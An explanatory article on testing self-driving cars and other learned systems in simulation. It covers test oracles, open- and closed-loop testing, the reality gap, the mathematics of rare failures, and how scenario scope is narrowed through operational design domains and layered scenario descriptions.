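# Simulated scenarios for validating machine-learning behaviour: why they are hard to build and how their scope is narrowed

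## What does it mean to validate a learned system by watching it in simulation?

Developers of self-driving cars, drones and service robots test their machines in simulated situations as well as in real streets and rooms. A computer program or a staged laboratory supplies the surroundings, the machine or its software responds, and someone then replays the run, measures it and judges whether the behaviour was good enough. These systems are *learned*, meaning that engineers trained them on data instead of writing out their rules. Reading the code reveals little about what such a system will do at a particular crossing, so testers have to put it in that situation and watch.

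Engineers and machine-learning researchers use the word *validation* for different things. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021), which reviews ninety papers, follows an engineering standard in which validation establishes whether a product meets the true needs of the people who depend on it. Verification checks the product against its specification, so a car can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the car to brake for every pedestrian who has been in view for a full second, and the car always does. A child who runs out from between two vehicles may be in view for less time than that, so the specification is wrong even though the code implements it correctly.

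Validating a machine-learning model usually means measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples the developers kept back from training. A pedestrian detector might find 99% of the people in such data, but developers can't tell from that figure whether the missing 1% are mostly people half hidden by vehicles, or whether the car brakes in time for the people the detector does find. Myllyaho and colleagues point to a study of self-configuring software in which a less accurate model did better than more accurate ones when the researchers used measures suited to the task.

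### A pedestrian behind a parked van

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo hit a nine-year-old pedestrian in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the collision in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph school zone when the child crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

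A *scenario* describes a course of events that the system must handle, including the setting, the other actors and their actions. "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" is a scenario, but a simulator can't run it until someone sets values such as her walking speed and her distance from the car. The *system under test* is whatever the tester is examining, which could be the whole car, the part that detects pedestrians in camera images, or the part that plans the braking.

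The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system. Its definition in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes geography, time of day, weather and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic. A dry street in daylight lies inside almost any urban ODD, but that doesn't mean anybody tested the car on such a street at school drop-off time, with children climbing out of a line of waiting cars.

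The regulation also distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are ordinary and foreseeable, from failure scenarios, in which a component breaks down. Driving past the van when nobody steps out is a nominal scenario, but it becomes a failure scenario if the camera stops working. Testers usually call a scenario *critical* if it brings the system close to failure or makes it fail. The European Commission associates the term more closely with exceptionally improbable conditions and weaknesses of the system.

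Whether the van scenario is critical depends on small quantities. For a crossing pedestrian, the regulation defines *time to collision* as the distance from the car to the pedestrian's line of movement, divided by the car's speed. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres a second, a pedestrian who appears 6 metres ahead leaves 0.79 seconds. Assume, purely for illustration, that the brakes take 7 metres a second off the car's speed every second. For a car with speed $v$, braking rate $a$, distance $d$ and a delay $t$ before the brakes bite, the speed at impact is

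$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)},$$

and where the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops in time. With a delay of 0.2 seconds it stops about 35 centimetres short of her. With a delay of 0.5 seconds it hits her at 5.2 metres a second, or roughly 12 mph. So a simulator that misstates the combined delay of camera, computer and brakes by three tenths of a second can turn a collision into a clean stop.

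The description itself can also be wrong. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. Its summary in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, working from video, later described five vehicles queued at a stop sign. The child got out of the right rear door of the last one and crossed in front of it. A tester who rebuilt the event from the earlier summary would place one stationary vehicle at the roadside, while a tester using the later account would build a line of waiting traffic, with a door opening on the side away from the approaching car. A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

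### What counts as a pass

Every run needs a verdict from a *test oracle*, the rule or person that decides whether the system passed. If the rule is "no contact", the Santa Monica car failed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's own model. If one accepts that model, the car passed under the rule "do no worse than an attentive human". NHTSA is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school, with children and double-parked vehicles nearby. The answer depends on how the car drove in the seconds before the child appeared, so measurements of its braking can't provide it.

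Regulators have tended to favour the human comparison. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the global rules a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 require driverless vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Someone still has to turn "competent" into a number for each scenario. Myllyaho and colleagues call the general difficulty the oracle problem. When a system acts on its own for long periods or adapts to its surroundings, its developers may be unable to say beforehand what the right outcome would be.

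### Open and closed loop

In *closed-loop simulation*, the system's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, the van approaches more slowly in the following images, and the pedestrian may have time to finish crossing. In *open-loop* testing, the system receives a recording that its outputs cannot change, and the tester compares those outputs with what a human driver did.

Open-loop testing is easy to run but can give badly misleading results. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a paper on a learned driving model, compared a basic and a full version of the model on 10,000 recorded examples. The basic version predicted paths closer to the expert's, but the full version drove far better in closed loop. In an open-loop test, the model's predictions don't affect what happens next. A slight steering error therefore has almost no effect on the result, whereas on a road it carries the car towards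 the kerb, where another error is more likely.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, likewise found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) summarises the experiments: across 45 models, mean squared error correlated only weakly with closed-loop success (r = 0.39), while the correlations for mean absolute error and two other measures exceeded 0.6. The models are old, but the mismatch arises because recordings cannot respond to any model's actions. Open-loop tests are still appropriate where no response is needed, such as when checking whether a detector finds a half-hidden pedestrian in a given image.

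### Three ways to set up a simulation

Simulations also differ in how much of the machine is real.

In a fully virtual simulation, the street, the van, the pedestrian and the body of the car are all software, and only the driving program will later run on the road. Myllyaho and colleagues describe a test in which researchers modelled real traffic situations, replaced one vehicle in each with a virtual self-driving car, and had the simulator report every breach of a declared safety constraint. Such tests are fast and endanger nobody, and developers can run them before building the machine. But they depend entirely on the simulator, whose validity is hard to prove.

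*Hardware-in-the-loop* simulation adds real components and feeds them simulated inputs. For the van scenario, engineers might point the car's actual camera at a screen that shows the rendered street. One team in the review connected a traffic simulator to a physical steering wheel and used the wheel's angle to measure lane-keeping. Such setups can expose faults that arise only when hardware and software interact. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. One said that software simulation may be enough for some functional behaviour but cannot reveal hardware failures or delays. The braking delay in the van example is one such delay.

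The remaining option is to place the complete machine in an artificial environment, which can be physical or virtual. In one case from the review, a real drone hovered in a laboratory while it followed a virtual cow through a virtual landscape. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a version for cars, in which an automated driving system controls a real vehicle while responding to simulated surroundings. Testing the whole machine gives a more precise picture of its behaviour, but a carelessly designed environment can still hide a fault. In a laboratory, a service robot for an elderly-care centre completed its set tasks of entering a room, finding a person and recognising them. In later tests, people responded to its prompt "touch me" by touching it anywhere except on the screen.

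The names for these set-ups vary. Myllyaho and colleagues call the complete-machine version "system-in-the-loop" and shorten it to SIL, which car engineers commonly use for *software*-in-the-loop, where no hardware takes part. The reviewers also concede that the line between an artificial environment and a mock-up of the real one can be arbitrary, which blurs the boundary between simulation and real-world trials. Practitioners mostly combine the set-ups. Nearly everyone Song and colleagues interviewed described a range from pure software to whole vehicles, and treated the results as different kinds of evidence that cannot replace one another.

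### Realism for the eye and realism for the camera

"Watching" a system in simulation covers two activities that are easily confused. In *visual validation*, an engineer watches a replay and judges the behaviour by eye. In the other activity, a camera-based system receives rendered images as its input. *Fidelity*, or how closely a simulation reproduces the features of reality that matter for a given test, means something different in each case.

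The engineer needs correct positions, speeds and timing, and a clear view of them. Coloured boxes on a grey plane may be enough to show that the car began to brake late, and photographic detail can be a hindrance. In *Boosting Visual Fidelity in Driving Simulations through Diffusion Models* (2024), nine people drove in a simulator with and without an image-generating model that made the scene look more like a photograph. Eight of the nine found the enhanced version more photorealistic. The average rating for how well the simulator supported the driving task was 3.3 out of 5 in both conditions, and one participant felt more confident with the plainer, higher-contrast picture. The study was small and tested people driving, not people judging a machine, so it applies to replays only by analogy.

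Simulated images for testing a camera-based system need to lead it to the same outputs as real ones would. The system may depend on textures or edges that people ignore, so *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) assesses fidelity for particular, unchanging perception systems. It pairs real driving images with synthetic copies from the same camera positions and runs three systems on both: one predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines. Images that are faithful enough for the lane-marking system may not be faithful enough for the steering system. The effect on perception also matters for simulated weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a rain simulator's intensity setting is not enough information, and that testers should check both whether the simulated rain resembles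 real rain and whether it worsens perception in the same way.

People and machines can judge images similarly. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people gave simulated road images an average visual-quality score of 3.89 and real ones 3.98. Driving models that process both images and language gave 4.23 and 4.32. But a tester wants to know whether the system behaves the same on simulated and real images, which these scores don't measure. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports a more direct check. The researchers recreated rendered car interiors inside a real vehicle, producing 53 pairs of images. Three people judged whether the scenes in each pair matched, and then the researchers ran the system on both versions. Its results agreed 89% of the time. That is respectable for early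 testing, which is the use the researchers propose, but in about one comparison in nine, the rendered scene was a misleading guide to what the system would do in the real one.

The *reality gap* is this kind of difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour in the matching real situation. Research on it goes well beyond images. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* counts 105 studies of perception, 56 of them on cameras, and 109 on whether the scenarios and the other road users are realistic. Even a simulated pedestrian who looks perfectly real is little help if her movements are unrealistic.

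### Why simulate at all

Danger is the most obvious reason to test in simulation, since nobody can send a child in front of a moving car to see what happens, and cost is a close second. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes exhaustive real-world testing as dangerous, costly and impractical, and practitioners at two of the companies in the study by Song and colleagues gave similar reasons for moving tests off the road.

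Road testing is also hard because fatal accidents are rare. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million test miles to show statistically that it causes fewer fatal accidents than human drivers do. In a simulator, a pedestrian can step out in front of the car in every run, and in exactly the same way each time. Engineers can then compare old and new versions of the software on identical events, which they can't do on a real street.

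Regulators now conditionally accept simulation as part of the evidence for a vehicle. The UN rules of June 2026 call for evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and UN News reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria. The European Commission set out criteria in 2022 for assessing results from virtual tools.

A tester using a simulator doesn't have to wait for a pedestrian to appear, but must decide where she stands, how fast she moves, whether she glances at the car, and what the driver behind does when the car brakes. Nobody can make these choices for every street, so testers narrow the scope, for example to one district, one range of speeds, or a single manoeuvre. Why is it so hard to make these choices so that testers learn something about a real street, and what can they still conclude about the system after narrowing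 the scope?

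## Why are good scenarios hard to write for a complex environment?

By 2020 researchers were routinely testing cars and robots in simulation, but they seldom examined whether their results were valid. Myllyaho and colleagues found 1,164 papers in four databases and kept the 90 that tested a working system in a realistic setting. Some papers used several validation methods, giving 104 uses in total. Of these, 31 were simulations, about two thirds of them on cars and robots, and 55 were trials of the actual system. Many of the virtual simulators came with only one or two example cases, and 76 of the 90 papers did not discuss the validity of their findings.

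The review describes the field only up to early 2020, and one researcher did most of the paper selection. Only three of the 90 papers describe a system already in use in industry.

More recently, Song and colleagues interviewed nine industry practitioners working in six countries and drew 13 challenges from their accounts. They sorted these into four groups: whether the scenarios are adequate, whether simulated results carry over to the finished vehicle, practical trouble with running and recording tests, and whether the evidence justifies a release. The interviewees said that rare situations are hard to anticipate and that existing scenario databases may lack the variety of real traffic. One warned that scenarios produced by optimisation or AI can differ from how people actually drive. The interviewees described several ways to add scenarios, such as mining road recordings, but no established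 way to tell when a collection is comprehensive or realistic enough.

Seven of the nine participants were existing contacts of the researchers, who relied on what participants said without observing their work. The study is good evidence that these problems exist at several companies, but not of how common they are across the industry.

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked test engineers at one large carmaker for their open problems, searched the literature for answers, and had the engineers judge the papers. Four practitioners proposed twelve questions, and five rated them for importance on a five-point scale. "How to handle infinite state space of test scenarios?" scored 3.2. Two questions tied for first at 4.4, both about *end-to-end* systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. One was how this design changes testing,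 and the other was how to argue that the testing was complete. With five raters, two people can shift an average by a whole point, so the ranking is rough.

The search found 1,389 papers, of which the researchers kept 17. Sixteen of those present ways to generate critical scenarios, and one addresses completeness, meaning whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. This imbalance is partly due to the search covering only end-to-end driving, but it fits what the interviewees at the other companies said.

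At a workshop, 21 of the carmaker's practitioners heard summaries of the 17 papers. They found most of the papers relevant but doubted that the generated scenarios were realistic. They also noted that even simple cases need many parameters, and that it was unclear which ones the researchers had varied. Another obstacle is that many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its engineers can't freely alter. These are first impressions from a single company, and nobody at the workshop had tried the methods.

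*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists realism, computing demands, simulator complexity and the oracle problem as open challenges in testing both drones and self-driving cars. Better software would help with several of these, but some of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect simulator, because the environment itself is large and unpredictable.

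### Too many combinations

To let a computer vary the details of the example with the pedestrian behind the parked van, a tester writes a *logical scenario*. This gives each detail as a parameter with a range, such as a walking speed of 1 to 2 metres a second. Choosing a value for every parameter produces a *concrete scenario*, which the simulator can run.

Twelve parameters are easy to find: the car's speed, the pedestrian's position, her walking speed, how near the car is when she sets off, the colour of her clothes, the van's position, the type of van, the grip of the road surface, rain, fog, the angle of the sun, and the position of the car behind. Each of these appears somewhere in the 32 papers that Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, compared. If the tester tries ten values of each, the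 number of concrete scenarios is

$$10^{12} = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000.$$

At 10 seconds each, the runs would take $10^{13}$ seconds of computing. A thousand machines working in parallel would need $10^{10}$ seconds, or about 317 years.

A million machines would finish the simulations in about 116 days, but adding three more parameters would raise that to 317 years. The simulations would still cover only one pedestrian, one van and one short stretch of road.

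Ten values may also be too few. Suppose the pedestrian can appear at 2, 4, 6 metres and so on up to 20. In the earlier braking example, with the car moving at 7.6 metres a second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car hits her at 4.8 metres a second if she appears 4 metres ahead, and stops in time if she appears 6 metres ahead. The tester can calculate from the braking formula that the car needs about 5.65 metres to stop. No such formula exists for the part of the system that recognises pedestrians, and a learned detector that works at 4 and 6 metres may fail at 5.

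The engineers in the study by Song, Nouri and colleagues reported, for example, that some clothing blends into the background, so the system partly or entirely misses the person wearing it. A tester who tries ten clothing colours against a single wall may never find a combination that causes this failure.

Many combinations in the full grid are impossible, such as heavy rain on a road with dry-weather grip, and testers sample or search the rest rather than running them all. But to discard the impossible combinations, testers need to know which conditions occur together. The carmaker's engineers also raised this difficulty, because the relationships between parameters can be complex and far from proportional. Whatever method testers choose, they will have to draw conclusions about an enormous number of situations from a very small share of them.

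### Failures are rare

Most of those runs would be uneventful, just as most driving is. A car would have to drive for a long time without a failure before its developers could say that failures are rare.

Let $p$ be the probability of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent of one another, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The developers want to rule out a failure rate of $p$ or worse with confidence $C$, say 95%. So they need a distance so long that a car with that failure rate would complete it cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

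$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C.$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the required distance is about three divided by the failure rate.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, uses the 2013 US road death rate as its benchmark: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, from a total of 32,719 deaths. With $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $C = 0.95$, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

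This distance assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person does, it rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below the benchmark, requires enough driving for about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious events require much less driving to measure. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a test with no injuries would need to cover under 4 million miles.

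The required distance depends on the benchmark and the confidence level. The benchmark counts deaths on all roads and in all kinds of vehicle, including motorcycles, because Kalra and Paddock had in mind a car that could drive anywhere a person can. A taxi service that operates in one city needs a different benchmark. At a confidence level of 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, the distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

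The car and its use must also stay the same throughout. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on a mailing list as saying that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strictly speaking, developers who update their software every few weeks are testing a new car each time. Strigini defends the conclusion, but says the long wait applies only if accident-free distance is the sole evidence of safety. Developers who also know, for example, how the car behaves in a well-chosen set of dangerous situations may be able to argue for its safety with fewer miles.

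### Why simulated miles don't simply replace real ones

It is easy to accumulate miles in a simulator. Zhong and colleagues mention that Waymo had reported more than 15 billion miles of virtual testing, well above the 8.8 billion in the RAND report, but virtual miles aren't interchangeable with real ones.

The $p$ in the formula is the failure rate for a particular kind of driving. Dangerous situations arise on their own in real traffic, but in a simulator the tester decides which ones occur and how often. A run of 275 million simulated miles without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate only in the simulation. To apply that bound to real roads, the tester has to show that the simulation contains the same dangers in the same proportions, and that the car would respond to them in the same way.

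Suppose a self-driving car handles double-parked vehicles so badly that they lead to two deaths in every 100 million real miles. The car is more dangerous than the average human driver, but it could drive forever in a simulator with no double-parked vehicles without revealing the fault. A million runs of the same thousand scenarios also add up to a great distance, but they aren't the independent miles that the formula requires.

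Testers can state the problem in a way that makes this dependence explicit. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), $X$ stands for the traffic conditions and the behaviour of the other vehicles in one run, and $f(X)$ measures how safely the run went. One could use the shortest time to collision, for instance. The quantity to estimate is

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big),$$

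the probability that safety falls to a threshold $\gamma$ or below when conditions follow the distribution $P_0$, which represents ordinary traffic. This approach gives a single risk figure, and testers don't have to demand a perfect result in every conceivable situation. They can also concentrate their runs on dangerous conditions and correct for having done so. But the answer is only as good as $P_0$. If pedestrians step out from behind vans half as often in the model as they do in reality, the estimated risk from such events will be about half what it should be.

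$P_0$ is hard to get right because the important events rarely appear in the data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) explains that most driving data contain almost no information about serious accidents, so the amount of data developers need grows dramatically as the events become rarer. The paper distinguishes this from the *curse of dimensionality*, in which the number of possible combinations grows rapidly as variables are added. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of variables, for example by training a neural network to compress a scene into a short code, but this doesn't add any examples of crashes to the data.

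Rarity also makes it hard to build software that recognises danger. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tried to predict the probability of a safety-critical event within a given time from the current moment. They found that existing methods tend either to be too cautious or to overlook real danger. This is because crashes are so rare. If one moment in a million leads to a crash, a program that always answers "safe" is right 99.9999% of the time but never warns of a crash. A program that catches every crash but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless moments raises about a thousand false alarms for each real one. A tester who uses this second program to pick out interesting scenarios from recordings will mostly be looking at ordinary driving.

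Some failures are rare even within a single scenario. One tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. The zero-failure formula applies here too, with runs in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of runs of one concrete scenario, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, so passing each scenario once would not be enough, even across a trillion scenarios.

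### Situations that nobody listed

A tester could run the parked-van scenario a billion times and never reproduce the Santa Monica crash, in which the child got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. Changing the parameters only varies the details of a situation that somebody has already described, so a tester who never thought of the queue has no parameter for it. Completing every test on the list doesn't show how many situations are missing.

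Scenarios can leave out even familiar hazards such as roadworks. In a 2021 survey of 32 papers, Zhong and colleagues sorted the scenario parameters into five layers: the layout of the road, permanent fixtures such as signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, the objects and people in the scene, and the weather and light. None of the papers varied temporary changes, and only one let testers move a traffic sign. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a construction site in the middle of a motorway may make the car's laser readings disagree with its stored map, so that it misjudges its own position. Convenience probably explains the omission, because most simulators came with ready-made vehicles, pedestrians and weather. The gap may have narrowed since 2021, but it shows that researchers can test one part of the environment intensively while leaving another part untested.

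Roads have lanes, signs and a highway code, so testers can describe a street fairly precisely with a phrase like "two lanes, with a van parked on the right", but they have no equivalent for open water. *AutonomyLens* (2026) argues that drones and boats operate in far less structured surroundings than cars, with wind, currents, lost satellite signals, animals and other autonomous machines. According to the paper, existing scenario languages are poorly suited to expressing such conditions, and current simulators don't support them adequately. The paper introduces a tool meant to fill this gap, so its account isn't neutral.

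Recordings of real operation can supply events that no tester would have invented. An interviewee in Song and colleagues' study suggested using large amounts of road data together with AI-generated scenarios to find unexpected combinations. But unusual events are about as rare in recordings as they are on the road. People also respond to a machine in ways that earlier recordings could not have captured, as the developers of the care-home robot learned when people touched it everywhere except on its screen.

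The rules for passing a test can be incomplete in the same way. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether the car acted correctly depends on how much it endangered other people and on whether the written rules forbid running the light outright. A tester who wrote "never cross a red light" without thinking of the truck would record a failure, even if crossing was the safest option.

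### Other people react

Simulated driving tests are hard to script because the system under test doesn't follow the script, and the other road users should react to what it does.

Suppose a tester programs a simulated pedestrian to step out four seconds into the test, and the car starts 40 metres away from her. At 7.6 metres a second, the car is 9.6 metres from her when she steps out, and it has to brake hard. The developers then release a more cautious version that passes parked vans at 5 metres a second. This version is still 20 metres away when she steps out, and it stops easily. It is safer in this situation, but the test no longer shows whether it can handle an emergency.

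The tester could instead have the pedestrian step out whenever the car comes within 9.6 metres. Every version then faces an emergency, but she behaves as if she were waiting for the car. Neither script includes the responses of a real pedestrian, who might see a slow car and decide to cross earlier, or make eye contact with a passenger and wait.

Replaying recorded traffic leads to a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that these simulations quickly become unrealistic once the tested car departs from the original car's path. If it brakes where the original driver didn't, the recorded car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit it. The simulator then registers a collision that an attentive human driver would have avoided.

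The alternative is to let the other road users make decisions during the run. The survey found no consensus on how to do this. Approaches range from setting only another vehicle's starting position and speed to controlling its movement at every step, which allows much more detailed behaviour but creates far more possibilities. If a driver can brake, hold speed or accelerate ten times a second, a 10-second run allows $3^{100}$ sequences, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Instead of listing them, testers give each simulated driver a *policy*, a rule or learned model that chooses the next action from the current situation. But then they need evidence that the policy resembles human driving, and a simulated driver that is too polite or too skilful will compensate for the tested car's mistakes.

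Researchers can also train the other simulated road users to create dangerous situations. One of the 17 papers that Song, Nouri and colleagues showed to the carmaker's engineers describes a simulated pedestrian rewarded for colliding with the car. The engineers thought this could enrich their scenarios. They were more doubtful about two methods that change the surroundings until the car breaks a requirement, because the resulting situations might be implausible. Someone also has to work out whether a crash with a pedestrian trained to collide reveals a weakness in the car or is one that no driver would have avoided.

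Several automated cars on the same street can get into trouble even if none of them makes an obvious mistake. Another of the 17 papers presents a method for finding deadlocks, in which each car waits for another to move. The carmaker's engineers considered deadlocks less urgent than collisions but thought they might matter more as automated vehicles become more common. A tester who scripts every car except one is unlikely to find a deadlock, because the scripted cars will drive on as instructed.

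## How is the scope of the scenarios narrowed?

Engineers make testing manageable by restricting what the scenarios cover. They usually limit the places and weather first, then choose a single function of the car to test, and then decide which details of the scene to vary. Each restriction reduces the amount of testing but also limits what the tester can claim about the car. In the parked-van example, which has twelve parameters and $10^{12}$ concrete scenarios, such restrictions can reduce the total to 1,200 runs.

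### Operating conditions

Testers first specify the ODD, because saying "the car is safe" means little without saying where and when. ISO 34503, an international standard for writing ODDs, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed). For the van, a tester might write "urban streets with a 25-mph limit, dry surface, daylight, pedestrians present".

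UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, shows how many scenarios an ODD can remove. Its first version allowed such systems to drive at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Children don't normally step out from behind parked vans on roads like that. But the ODD only describes the conditions the system was designed for, and the system can still meet others, such as a driver climbing out of a broken-down car.

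A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. With the illustrative figures from the van example (a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s²), a car needs 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 100 metres from 130 km/h. The sensors therefore have to recognise a stationary obstacle more than four times as far away. Tests under the original limit still support claims about slow motorway traffic, but they give no evidence that the system can recognise obstacles far enough away at the higher speed.

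### One function, one requirement

Next, the engineer picks one task for the car and a rule for judging whether the car passes. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a *test case* as a scenario together with its pass and fail criteria.

Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann (2023), in *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios*, tested a "traffic jam chauffeur", which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance in dense traffic. They focused on one risk, that another car suddenly cuts in, and judged each run by time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. A run counted as safe if this time never dropped below five seconds, and as critical if it did. A collision counted as a severe failure.

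In one run, the other car cut in so closely that the tested car braked hard. The test relied on a single measure, time to collision, which didn't register the event because the other car was moving faster and the gap was growing. The braking showed up only in the speed record. Dahmen and colleagues recommend adding a measure of distance for the next round.

Requirements can also conflict. A car that brakes violently at every shadow will rarely hit a pedestrian, but the driver behind may run into it. If a tester checks "don't hit the pedestrian" in one set of runs and "don't brake without cause" in another, the car may pass both sets without facing a situation where the two requirements conflict. The tester can then claim that the car meets each requirement separately, but not that it meets both at once.

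### Describing the scene in layers

The engineer now needs an orderly list of what the scene contains. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, used a layered description for this, and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended it to cities. Their six layers are:

1. the road, with its permanent markings, signs and traffic lights;
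2. roadside structures, such as buildings, trees and guardrails;
3. temporary changes to either of these, such as roadworks;
4. dynamic objects, which include people, animals and vehicles;
5. environmental conditions, such as light, rain, wind and a wet or icy surface;
6. digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles and the current state of a traffic light.

The boundaries between layers can be unintuitive. A parked van belongs to the fourth layer even though it isn't moving. A falling tree also belongs to the fourth layer, but once it lies across the road it belongs to the third. The layers also differ between versions of the model. In the five-layer version that Zhong and colleagues used in their survey, signs and lights make up the second layer, whereas Scholtes and colleagues put them in the first. So two teams that both report varying "Layer 2" may have varied different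 things.

Of the twelve van parameters, eight belong to the layer for dynamic objects (the pedestrian, the van and the two cars) and four to the layer for environmental conditions. The other four layers have no parameters, so none of the trillion scenarios included a hedge that hides the pavement, a temporary lane or a traffic light that has just changed.

An engineer can also leave out whole layers. Scholtes and colleagues point out that testers can examine a planning function without roadside structures and environmental conditions, but not a perception function, since buildings and rain affect what the sensors pick up. However, omitting the environmental layer can affect even a planning test, because that layer includes the state of the road surface. If a wet road reduces a car's braking deceleration from 7 to 4 m/s², a car travelling at 7.6 m/s needs 8.7 metres to stop instead of 5.65,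 and it hits a pedestrian who appears 6 metres ahead. A tester who leaves the weather out of a planning test therefore still has to choose a grip for the road, and a pass at that grip doesn't show that the car would pass on a more slippery road.

### From words to numbers

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of scenario in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, because people at different stages of development need incompatible descriptions of the same events. Experts who look for hazards need ordinary language, technical requirements need measurable quantities with ranges, and a simulator needs exact values in a file it can read. Both researchers and companies adopted the three levels.

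A *functional scenario* describes the events in words from an agreed vocabulary, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the car". The other two levels, logical and concrete scenarios, describe those events with numbers.

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, put this in mathematical terms. In simplified form, a logical scenario is a function

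$$L : X \to C,$$

where $X$ is the set of permitted parameter values and $C$ is the set of concrete scenarios. For the van, one might choose

$$X = [2, 11] \times [2, 12] \times [1, 2] \times [0.5, 2],$$

for the car's speed in metres a second, its distance in metres when the pedestrian sets off, her walking speed in metres a second, and the sideways gap in metres between the van and the path of the car. The point $(7.6,\ 6,\ 1.5,\ 1)$ in $X$ gives one concrete scenario.

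Even when these numbers are fixed, what happens in a run depends on how the car responds. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish the conditions a tester specifies before a run from the events the run produces, since "concrete scenario" can mean either. Two versions of the driving software can produce quite different events under the same conditions, so a tester comparing them has to reuse the conditions rather than the recorded events.

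This step also limits what the tester can vary, since a detail with no coordinate in $X$ can't vary independently. If nobody provides a parameter for hesitation, the simulated pedestrians will never differ in how much they hesitate. The alternative is an *abstract scenario*, which states constraints and leaves everything else free. For example, "At some moment a pedestrian enters the car's lane from behind a stationary vehicle" would permit hesitation, running, and a bus in place of the van. But an abstract scenario is harder to turn into simulation runs, because software has to find events that satisfy the constraints, and for some constraint languages no general procedure can do so. Generating thousands of concrete scenarios from a logical one, by contrast, usually takes seconds.

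### Ranges from recordings

Engineers often get the ranges from recorded traffic. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes the procedure for motorways. Engineers record a drive, identify the concrete scenarios in it, and assign each one to a logical scenario that fits its values. If none fits, they create one.

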